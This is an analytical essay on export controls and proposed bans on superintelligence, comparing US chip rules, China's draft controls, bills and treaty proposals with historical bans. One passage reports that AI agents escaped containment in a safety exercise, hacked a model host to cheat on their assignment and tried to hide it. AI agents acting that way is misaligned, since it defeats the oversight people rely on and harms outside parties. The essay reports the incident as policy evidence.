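The Biden administration tried to address diversion and renting through a worldwide system. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies would have faced few limits, most other countries would have had caps on chip imports, and countries under arms embargoes would have been refused chips. The rule also controlled the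 weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models, but exempted models whose weights were already public.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration ordered officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). One reason it gave, quoted by the risk-research company Kharon, was that the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The order means nobody knows whether the caps would have worked.

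In June 2026 the government restricted AI models directly when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop exporting its latest Mythos and Fable models to any country or foreign national. His letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might obtain them (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Anthropic said it would disable the models worldwide. Because the restriction was based on feared end use, the government could act against a named product within days, but the ban also cut off harmless users.

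Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a US chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Under its main test, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million points of total processing performance to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. This threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that work as a unified whole count as one. The owner also needs a licence to start such a service with chips it already has, and existing services have 90 days to get one.

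The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Lutnick sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are largely exempt. The same document formally repealed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights. The administration has abandoned the worldwide tiers but restored a small part of them for these five countries.

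A Chinese company could next try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It would lose some efficiency, because large training runs need fast connections between chips. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models in China and run them abroad.

### China's draft controls

China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. The draft from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), covers 40 technologies, of which 23 concern AI. It would ban the export of some, such as AI that writes and alters malicious software by itself, and require a licence for others. The consultation closed on 15 November. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies.

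According to a Chinese magazine article, 荣 (2026), *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, the draft would require a licence to export a large model's core technology if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranked among the world's ten most capable. The ranking test adjusts automatically as technology improves, which the American computer ceiling never did, but it means a company can lose or gain the right to export because of what its competitors release.

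Technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers would be exempt. As 荣 notes, Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 would be covered because of its size, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be exempt despite its top-ten ranking because anyone can download it. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. New open-source releases would get simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

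The ministry says one aim is to prevent misuse. The exemption does not serve that aim well, because a criminal can use a downloaded model as easily as a secret one. The exemption makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology under Chinese ownership. 荣 links the draft to Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to a takeover by Meta that Beijing blocked in April 2026. The exemption is also realistic, since no export office can recall a file that people worldwide have copied.

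### Delaying a rival and preventing a use

Governments use export controls to delay rivals and to prevent forbidden uses. A control meant to delay a rival can succeed even if some goods get through, as long as the rival gets fewer of them, gets them later or pays more, and the time gained is worth the lost trade. A control meant to prevent a use has to keep the necessary goods from nearly everyone who would misuse them.

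The chip controls have had some success as a delaying measure. AsiaOne credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, though Chinese companies are narrowing the gap. Chinese companies would presumably have bought many more chips on an open market, so even a million diverted chips do not show that the controls failed. The downside is harder to judge. The controls give Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic chipmakers, and the delay may not be worthwhile if it helps to create a strong competitor.

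The encryption limit also delayed the spread of strong encryption abroad. Most foreigners used whatever encryption came with their browser, so for several years much of the world's web traffic had weak protection. The limit failed to keep strong encryption from criminals and hostile governments, who could download Zimmermann's program.

The 12-million-point threshold is likewise much better suited to delay than to prevention. At typical efficiency, 760 H100 chips would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a rented cluster of that size would be little help in training a leading model. But the same cluster is more than enough to run a model that is already trained for hacking or weapons research.

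## Where proposals for tool-only AI would draw the line

People who want to forbid superintelligence but keep tool AI legal have to decide which AI systems are too dangerous to build, a decision that isn't needed to limit computing power through an export rule. Since March 2025, they have published at least four different answers.

### What the proposals forbid and permit

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is the shortest and least specific of the proposals. It describes superintelligence only in general terms, sets no technical threshold and names no authority to apply one. This vagueness probably helped it attract signatures from people who agree on little else, but no court could enforce it as written.

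The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has two definitions of superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). One is a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks. The other is a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The bill defines a "precursor" trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and according to Reason nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of them. Reason and Roll Call between them describe five:

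- automating AI research or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving people
- modifying its own functions

The bill's temporary pause would apply to any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. After the pause, companies building such systems would need a charter from the new Department of Artificial Intelligence.

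The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, would instead draw the line by the kind of system. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay he revised heavily in March 2025, Aguirre (2023) wants to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The web edition of *Keep the Future Human* defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with one or two of these properties could stay legal, under rules that tighten as it gains more. A system with all three would need approval in advance, and its developer would be liable for any harm, even without proof of fault. Aguirre would also ban any system that takes more than 10²⁷ operations to train or performs more than 10²⁰ operations a second when running.

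The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a draft treaty in November 2025 with a far lower limit. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper figure is about a twentieth of what outsiders usually estimate was used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. People could still use existing models, much as Americans may keep machine guns registered before the 1986 freeze. The treaty's governing body could make exceptions for fields it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

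### Five kinds of test

Most of these proposals combine several tests, and each test has a fairly close relative among earlier bans.

| Kind of line | Test in the AI proposals | Closest earlier rule | Weakness it would inherit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | Superintelligence, or the ability to disempower humanity | The US funding ban on dangerous pathogen research | Competent reviewers can make different forecasts |
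| Combined properties | Autonomy, generality and intelligence, all high | The 2022 chip rule, which required both high performance and fast connections | Manufacturers can weaken one property just enough |
| Mechanism | AI that improves AI or modifies itself | The federal definition of a machine gun | Engineers can design a borderline mechanism |
| Quantity | Operations used in training | Limits on uranium enrichment and computer exports | The number can drift away from the danger |
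| Purpose | Exceptions for medicine and other narrow uses | The Chemical Weapons Convention | The same system can serve permitted and forbidden purposes |

The mechanism test is the easiest to design around. Reason describes recursive self-improvement as AI that iteratively designs and builds better AI, and notes that the bill uses the term once without defining it. Suppose a company's AI designs its own successor, but an engineer has to click "approve" before each training run. A prosecutor would call this self-improvement, and the company would answer that a human made every decision. The court would then face an argument like the one over bump stocks, where the shooter's steady forward push helped keep the rifle outside the definition of a machine gun.

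A test of combined properties has a similar gap. A company could sell a general and highly capable model that only answers questions and so lacks autonomy. A customer could then add a short program that feeds the model's answers back to it as new instructions and lets it run commands. The program would work like a conversion device, but would be easier to make than a switch for a Glock. Aguirre's test would therefore have to cover what a model can readily become, as the machine-gun law covers weapons that can readily be restored to automatic fire. An early summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, did include systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level.

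Purpose plays only a small part in these proposals. That seems sensible for general models, because the same model can draft a contract and attack a computer network. Purpose is a much better test for a program that can do only one thing.

### The objection to defining a crime by its outcome

Developers measure most of a model's abilities only after training it, so when a company decides whether to train one, nobody can know for certain whether it will count as superintelligence. That uncertainty is a serious legal defect in a law that carries up to 20 years in prison. American courts can strike down a criminal law that does not give people fair notice of what it forbids, and Montana's supreme court rejected "reasonable and prudent" as a speed limit for that reason.

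Even after training, it may be unclear whether a system meets a definition. Keep the Future Human objects to defining AGI as "human-level AI" because it leaves open which humans and which capabilities. The bill's first definition has the same problem. A court would have to decide whether to compare the system with an average adult or a specialist, and how to count domains, since tax law might be one domain or fifty. The definition based on disempowering humanity is even harder to apply. Evaluators can test hacking and persuasion separately, but they can't safely test whether a system could actually disempower humanity.

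The bill's penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly disregarding a substantial risk, so a developer who was genuinely surprised would have a defence. But a jury would have to decide how likely superintelligence had looked before the training run, and reviewers of pathogen research already find it hard to agree on forecasts of this kind. An outcome definition would probably work best against a company that has announced superintelligence as its goal, as several have, though it would predictably lead companies to make fewer such announcements.

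### Compute limits and precursor traits as proxies

The usual reply to this objection is that the law can regulate something checkable in place of the outcome. Compute is the clearest case, because a developer can estimate it before starting:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (the pieces of text or other data it learns from) takes about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer would know in advance that the run was within Aguirre's cap, subject to the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, and forbidden under MIRI's draft.

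Compute limits therefore answer the complaint about fair notice. They are less convincing as a measure of danger, because nobody has shown that the danger begins at any of the proposed thresholds. A 2025 Senate bill on testing advanced AI used a fourth figure, 10²⁶, according to Congress Docket, so the highest threshold is 1,000 times the lowest. Some of this spread reflects the thresholds' different purposes. Aguirre's cap is a backstop behind other rules, MIRI wants a wide safety margin, and the figures in the two bills determine which systems need a regulator's attention.

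A limit on training computation would also have to fall over time to keep forbidding the same abilities, because developers learn to achieve them with less computation. The American ceiling on computer exports only had to rise. Lowering a limit is politically harder, because each reduction makes somebody's legal work illegal. MIRI's draft would restrict research that makes training more efficient, so that the limit would not have to fall as quickly. The 2025 bill would let the energy secretary propose a new definition, which Congress would have to approve.

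A developer might also try to keep a model's official compute total low by training it on the output of a larger one. In an appendix to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes counting every computation whose result, if different, could have changed the model's output. On a plain reading, that includes the computation used to train the larger model. The definition is good in principle, but an auditor would need records from every company whose models contributed data.

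Precursor traits give less warning than compute, since someone has to build a model before anyone can test it. But they are closer to the danger and would presumably show up in weaker systems first. Some traits are easier to check than others. An evaluator can set a hacking task and see whether the model completes it, but "deceiving people" is much vaguer and, read literally, includes a program that bluffs at poker.

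### Two systems under each test

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a natural example of tool AI. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, which helps biologists understand diseases and look for drugs. A current coding agent is at the other extreme. It is a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it work for a day without human help, writing programs, running them and correcting its mistakes.

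| Test | Protein-structure predictor | General coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outperforms people in most cognitive domains | No | Arguable |
| Can disempower humanity | No | Probably not, but hard to test |
| Shows any one precursor trait | Arguably | Yes |
| High autonomy, generality and intelligence | No, only high ability at one task | Probably yes |
| Modifies its own functions | No | Arguably |
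| Exceeds the compute limit | Depends on the model and the limit | Yes at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, possibly at 10²⁷ |
| Has one narrow purpose | Yes | No |

AlphaFold easily passes all of these tests except perhaps the one for the weapons trait. Many toxins are proteins, so someone designing a more dangerous one might use a structure predictor to check whether an altered version would keep its shape. If that counts as helping to design a biological weapon, the bill would ban one of the most useful scientific tools AI has produced, because one trait is enough. Its sponsors surely don't intend this. A court might avoid the result by requiring substantial help, or by requiring that a trait also be capable of leading to superintelligence.

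Compute limits also produce odd results for protein models. The second version of AlphaFold took roughly 3 × 10²¹ operations to train, which is below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring. But ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴, just above the threshold for MIRI's ban, even though it can't run a company or hack a bank. A medical exception would solve the problem, but an official would again have to judge purposes.

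The coding agent is hard to classify for the opposite reason. Its makers sell it as a tool, and it does bounded tasks that a person sets. But the underlying model can usually also discuss medicine, write advertisements and plan a holiday, so "coding" describes the product better than the system. Whether the agent modifies its own functions depends on what counts as a function. If it writes itself a new search program, it has changed what it can do without changing its parameters.

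The sponsors' summary of the bill, dated 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and a good coding agent arguably does that already. The bill they introduced three weeks later requires a system to exceed people in most domains, so whether it covers such an agent is more debatable. But the change helps the agent's makers very little because of the precursor traits.

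### Does the 2026 bill ban existing products?

Reason bases its claim that the bill would outlaw today's leading systems on their ability to automate AI research and on another trait the bill lists. The sponsors wrote in their September press release that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". The article also cites a November estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in research. A doubling may not count as a "great" acceleration, but the bill also covers automation of any degree.

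There is also evidence for other traits. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide the cheating. Sanders cited the incident when announcing the bill.

The sponsors have not answered the criticism directly. Casar's assurance that the bill would not pause all AI systems came two months before the article, and it was about the pause, not the ban on traits. The two provisions work poorly together, because if today's leading models show a forbidden trait, the ban would already apply to them, and the pause and the charters would matter only for large systems with none of the six traits.

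Sanders and Casar's summary supports a better defence, because it would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A company could then keep its product by removing the forbidden capability, and the ban would work partly like a safety standard. Removal might be feasible for help with weapons design, which few customers need. It looks much harder for AI research, which consists largely of ordinary programming and data analysis, because a coding agent that could do neither would have few buyers.

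In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, which might attract Republican votes. That bill would presumably drop the traits on weapons and deception, so it would no longer risk covering AlphaFold. But when an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, Casar referred to the September bill, where the relevant trait is the capacity to automate AI research. Unless the sponsors rewrite that trait, the narrower bill would probably still cover the coding agent.

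## Why some lines held and others moved

Every test in the AI proposals resembles one that lawmakers have tried before, and some of those worked much better than others. The table compares the earlier tests on the four questions for judging a partial ban.

| Ban | Forbidden form rare? | Permitted uses survived? | Test stable? | Same outcome without the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Unlikely |
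| Biological weapons | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Nuclear weapons (NPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| Iran's enrichment cap | Until 2019 | Yes | No | No |
| Machine guns | Not since conversion devices spread | Yes | Wording yes, interpretation no | Partly |
| Gain-of-function research | Too early to tell | Some suspended | No | Unknown |
| Embryos past 14 days | Yes | Yes | So far | Yes, until about 2016 |
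| Cloned children | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Gene-edited children | Three known births | Yes | Tightened | Unclear |
| Encryption exports | No | Yes, but weakened | No | For determined users |
| Computer exports | Only briefly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| AI chips to China | No | Yes | No | No |

The chemical and nuclear weapons treaties are the best precedents, because their lines mostly held and the rules probably made a large difference. The cloning ban and the 14-day rule for embryo research held equally well, but those rules probably made less difference, because few people wanted a cloned child and for 25 years no laboratory could grow an embryo past 14 days.

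### Seven explanations

A line may hold because the forbidden form is easy to recognise. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists clear lines among the conditions that favour arms control. A nuclear test is the best example, since seismic stations can detect one from another continent and no NPT member can justify one as a peaceful project such as digging a canal. But a Glock switch, which makes a pistol fire automatically, is just as recognisable, and converted pistols have spread anyway. A clear line settles whether someone broke the rule, but that helps little if nobody is checking or the offender doesn't care.

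If a banned technology requires a scarce material, governments can control the material. Sandberg observes in *Differential Technology Development* that governments could not keep the general secrets of the bomb but could restrict its raw materials and key components. AI chips are the strongest evidence against this explanation. Very few companies can make the best ones, yet up to a million restricted chips may have reached China. One difference is that Nvidia sells chips in bulk to ordinary businesses, whereas there is no open market in weapons-grade uranium.

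It should also help a line hold if getting from the legal form to the illegal one takes a lot of work, because other people then have time to notice. Conversion devices support this, since a single small part separates the two forms. Edited embryos are the main counterexample, because only a routine embryo transfer separates the two, yet edited children remain very rare.

Perhaps bans hold when hardly anyone wants what they forbid. Sandberg thinks the ban on reproductive cloning succeeded simply because demand was very low. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this explanation. Governments have undertaken or considered more than 30 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Some lost interest for their own reasons, but South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes largely because of American pressure.

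Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, and the contrast between the chemical and biological treaties is good evidence for their view. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reports that the strongest widely used system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, while weaker predecessors had significant ones. The 2015 Iran deal is the best counterexample. Inspectors could measure Iran's compliance, but inspections can't give a country a reason to keep complying, and the cap collapsed after the United States withdrew.

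Treaties with inspections may also do well partly because governments accept inspectors where they have least to hide. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on the trade-off. One side needs transparency to be sure the other is complying, but transparency can also expose weaknesses the other could exploit in a war.

Punishment seems to have deterred scientists. No gene-edited child is known to have been born since a Chinese court imprisoned He Jiankui. But the threat of prison has not stopped conversion devices from spreading. Sandberg's explanation is that researchers and businesses depend on funding, prestige and legal certainty, whereas criminals are already breaking the law. Decades of drug enforcement fit this explanation, since drug use remained widespread while research on the drugs fell drastically. Heavy penalties can therefore harm permitted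 work more than the forbidden trade. There is usually nobody to penalize a government that breaks an agreement with other governments, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* notes that such agreements rely instead on each government's fear that if it breaks the agreement, others will too.

The effect of norms is hard to separate from that of law, because legislators tend to ban what people already condemn. The best evidence that norms restrain researchers is the New York team that stopped growing human embryos before day 14, although only guidelines set that limit. The strongest counterexample is Biopreparat, where senior scientists knowingly developed biological weapons for the Soviet Union.

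None of the seven explanations fits every case. A combination fits best: a line tends to hold if few people want the forbidden form, or if those who want it need something large or scarce that others can watch and withhold. Encryption software and conversion devices met neither condition. But a dozen cases are too few to test seven explanations well, especially when nuclear weapons combine so many of the features that help a line hold. Two further bans provide a small check.

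### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide weapons, and some lasers can also burn the retina. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland proposed declaring it illegal to use lasers against people. Most governments thought antipersonnel lasers were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck 1996). Doswald-Beck was a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which campaigned for a ban.

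Their attitude changed in 1995. A Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, and the US Army was close to buying a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch, which campaigned alongside the ICRC, reported that at least five American laser weapons existed as prototypes. The army had sent two of them to the Gulf War but had not used them.

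The United States at first opposed a ban on blinding laser weapons because it might restrict useful lasers. In January 1995 its delegate said this problem outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The Pentagon reversed its position in September after pressure from campaigners and members of Congress, and governments adopted the ban in October.

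The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) forbids the use or transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It still allows ordinary military lasers. Armies must take feasible precautions against blinding anyone with them, but incidental blinding from legitimate use, including use against optical equipment, is not a violation.

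The protocol defines blindness partly by a score on an eye chart. An eye specialist told delegates that this measure suited cataracts, which blur vision, better than laser injuries, which destroy parts of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number so they could tell whether anyone had broken the rule. Ten governments also wanted the protocol, which has no inspectors, to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification.

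The line between banned and permitted lasers has two weak points. A laser aimed at binoculars does nothing to the binoculars but blinds the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that this is deliberate blinding, which the exception for optical equipment does not excuse. Armies are also allowed to use lasers that only dazzle, but a laser that dazzles at one distance causes permanent injury at a shorter one. Human Rights Watch warned in *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) that dazzlers could be "blinding laser weapons in disguise".

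The protocol has nonetheless done well. On 5 October 1995, the day negotiators settled the text, the Pentagon ordered the army to stop its rifle-laser programme, and Norinco reportedly withdrew its product. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* claims that nobody has ever produced blinding lasers or used them in war. The claim about production is too strong, because prototypes existed and China's military newspaper described "home-made blinding laser weapons" in the army's possession in December 2015. But there is no sign of the mass blinding of soldiers that the ICRC feared. Permitted lasers are flourishing, and Keller (2026), in *The Pentagon wants to field laser weapons at scale within 3 years*, describes an American push for high-energy lasers, prompted by Iranian drone attacks.

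The case of blinding lasers only half fits the pattern. The ICRC expected a blinding laser to cost no more than an ordinary rifle, so there was no scarce input to control. Demand was fairly weak because armies had other ways to disable soldiers, but two manufacturers had products nearly ready. The low price may have helped. Experts told the ICRC in 1991 that rich countries would have such weapons to themselves for at most 20 or 30 years, and Human Rights Watch thinks this helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had them.

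### The Montreal Protocol's essential uses

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, notably the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It is close to a total ban on these chemicals, but it lets members ask for exemptions. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/25*, which members adopted in 1992, a use is essential only if it meets two conditions:

- It is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life.
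- There is no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

Even then, members may make more of the chemical only if they have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and existing or recycled stocks are not enough. A government normally has to nominate a use at least nine months before the meeting that decides on it. A panel of technical experts recommends how much to allow and for how long, and considers which earlier exemptions should end.

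The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which used CFCs to propel the medicine. In 2013 parties to the Montreal Protocol were still considering requests for the following year, but manufacturers were switching to other propellants, and the exemption had almost disappeared by the middle of the decade. It ended because the second condition, the lack of a feasible alternative to CFCs, no longer applied, even though patients still needed inhalers.

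The rest of the treaty has changed often. The text reprinted in *1987 Montreal Protocol* (1987) lists adjustments and amendments up to 2018. Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without waiting for every parliament to ratify the change. The ozone limits became stricter as substitutes made the restricted product unnecessary, whereas the American ceiling on computer exports kept rising.

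In 2013 the head of the treaty's secretariat told members that all 183 countries that had reported data were in full compliance, according to UNEP's record. That figure depended on what governments reported. In 2018 atmospheric scientists found that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery. Global production of the main ozone-destroying chemicals has still fallen by about 99 percent.

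The Montreal Protocol fits the pattern better than the laser ban. People still wanted refrigerators, but they didn't mind giving up CFCs once companies could sell them a substitute. Governments could also find the chemical plants that made most CFCs, and measurements of the air could reveal cheating.

### What comparative studies conclude

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) attribute the success or failure of arms control to its desirability and feasibility. Desirability here means a weapon's military value weighed against how horrible people find it, and feasibility means the social and political conditions for an agreement. According to CNAS (2022), the think tank that published the study, the cases range from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties and include both successes and failures.

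Sandberg looks beyond weapons to bans on products such as margarine, which Canada prohibited from 1886 to 1949, and digital tape recorders. Bans tend to work if the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, if few people want it, or if there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail if people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, or have strong reasons to want it. Sandberg adds that none of the bans was fully effective.

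Other researchers chose their cases more narrowly. Vermeer picked four technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and found that agreement on norms mattered in each. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Based on its author's own qualitative assessment, it attributes past agreements partly to how easily outsiders could observe the weapons and distinguish them from civilian technology.

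Wasil and colleagues and Sandberg reached different conclusions partly because they chose different cases. Wasil and colleagues studied security agreements among governments that often distrusted one another, so inspection naturally looked essential. Sandberg's wider collection includes cloning, which required no inspection because hardly anyone wanted it. The two findings are compatible if inspection matters mainly where demand is strong.

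### The selection problem

Governments find it easiest to ban things they can do without. A 1977 convention, for example, forbids armies to cause widespread, long-lasting or severe damage by modifying the weather. The United States had tried cloud seeding in Vietnam with limited results, and Sandberg notes that militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. The convention's good record is therefore weak evidence about whether a ban could restrain a useful weapon. Countries also choose which treaties to join, and India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the NPT.

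Hidden violations make bans look more successful than they are. A researcher who surveyed arms control in 1985 would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, because the Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat was still secret. Hidden violations also distort comparisons between treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to document attacks, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, so its shorter list of recent violations is not evidence of better compliance.

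The opposite bias is that historians may overlook weapons nobody built, because these leave few traces. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped plans for radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust over an enemy. Governments later tried and failed to agree on a treaty against such weapons, yet no army is known to have adopted them. If the treaty had passed, people would probably now credit it with preventing their adoption.

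Comparing places with and without a rule can correct some of these errors. For example, the American states that never banned cloning have no cloned children either. The evidence that a rule mattered is strongest when someone gave up something they had already paid for. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed their declared stockpiles, and the US Army had to give up a laser it was about to buy.

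### Does everything possible get built?

Some people think bans can only postpone a technology. Sandberg quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technology completion conjecture that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that any possible technology could provide. For instance, Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century, and engineers had built most of one by 1991.

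In *The future of AI is already written*, Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate work, argues that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, and that bans "only delay the inevitable". It acknowledges human cloning and American nuclear power as apparent counterexamples but thinks people have much less control than these suggest. Mechanize has a commercial interest in this view, though that does not make it wrong. The Cosmos Institute replies that the belief is "more akin to faith than law", because people have steered technology before.

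AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* gives a longer list of technologies that people could have pursued but did not, or stopped pursuing for decades. Between 1978 and 2013, American companies started no nuclear reactor that they went on to finish, largely because regulation had made new ones uneconomic. Opposition has prevented much of the research on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. The article acknowledges that Soviet cheating weakens its biological weapons example, and that most of its evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years.

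Confident forecasts that a technology is inevitable have also been wrong. According to Karpf's *The Myth of Technological Inevitability*, the magazine *WIRED* repeatedly presented human cloning as the future between 1997 and 2002. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that strong technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own logic and dictates social change, does not fit much of human history.

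No counterexample can refute Bostrom's conjecture, because it sets no deadline and someone could still clone a child next century. Fisher and Severini (2025) find in *Making AI Inevitable* that debates about whether AI will transform society similarly depend on philosophical disagreements about the history of technology. A claim that bans never delay anything for long would be easier to test, and the record contradicts it. But many of the long delays involve things that were expensive, unpopular or not very useful, so they are weaker evidence about a technology that many people want.

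Even if the conjecture is true, delaying a technology can be worthwhile. Sandberg points out that the order in which technologies arrive often depends on chance and can greatly change the harm they do. If doctors had developed vaccines before the first long sea voyages, Europeans might not have carried such deadly epidemics to the Americas.

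## Whether the precedents apply to AI

People who want to ban superintelligence often cite earlier bans as evidence that theirs could succeed. In steps, this argument from precedent is:

1. Some partial bans have worked.
2. They worked because few people wanted the forbidden form, or because those who wanted it needed something large or scarce that others could watch and withhold.
3. AI meets at least one of these conditions, or governments could make it do so.
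4. A ban on the most dangerous form of AI could therefore work.

The chemical and nuclear weapons treaties support the first premise well. The second is weaker because it rests on about a dozen cases, and blinding lasers only partly fit it. But most of the disagreement is about whether AI meets the conditions.

Critics tend to list ways AI differs from uranium. AI Impacts replies that all technologies are different, and that some differences make regulation easier. The relevant differences are those that make people want the forbidden form more or make its inputs harder to control. For example, uranium is radioactive and chips are not, which matters because inspectors can detect radiation.

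The conclusion is fairly modest. Someone could accept that a ban would work and still oppose it, perhaps because superintelligence might cure diseases sooner.

### What AI shares with earlier technologies

The best evidence that AI meets the conditions is that large training runs need scarce equipment. Even AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) acknowledges that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and relies on machines from a single supplier, ASML. The article predicts that this concentration will be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong reasons to catch up.

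Large clusters of chips are also conspicuous, at least to the electricity company, because they use so much power. To perform 10²⁶ operations in three months, a developer would need about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at typical efficiency. With cooling and other equipment, the chips would draw roughly 45 to 60 megawatts, about as much as 40,000 to 50,000 American homes.

Smuggling is the main evidence on the other side. If the 750,000 to a million restricted chips thought to have reached China were each as fast as an H100, they could fill 25 to 33 clusters of that size. Smuggling on this scale would defeat a ban that depended on export controls. It is weaker evidence against a treaty that China had joined, because Chinese officials would then have a reason to look for unregistered chips.

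A ban on the most dangerous form of AI would mainly concern the few developers that can train the largest models. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes the industry as decentralised, noting that companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments only two. But private ownership is not necessarily an obstacle to a ban, since international inspectors already visit private chemical plants.

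AI may also be easier to restrict by treaty than nuclear weapons in one respect. A government that builds a bomb usually gains from having it, but a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its makers along with everyone else. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that nobody can use the power of superintelligence if it kills everyone. On this view, people want superintelligence only because they misunderstand it, and demand could collapse once they see the danger.

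Some people in the industry appear to share this concern. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). The employees have commercial reasons to play down the danger, which makes their concern more credible. But they asked for the means to slow down, which is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping.

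Demand for superintelligence will probably stay high among leaders who think they can control it. Whether they could is perhaps the most important disagreement in the debate, and nobody can safely settle it by building a superintelligence.

### How AI differs

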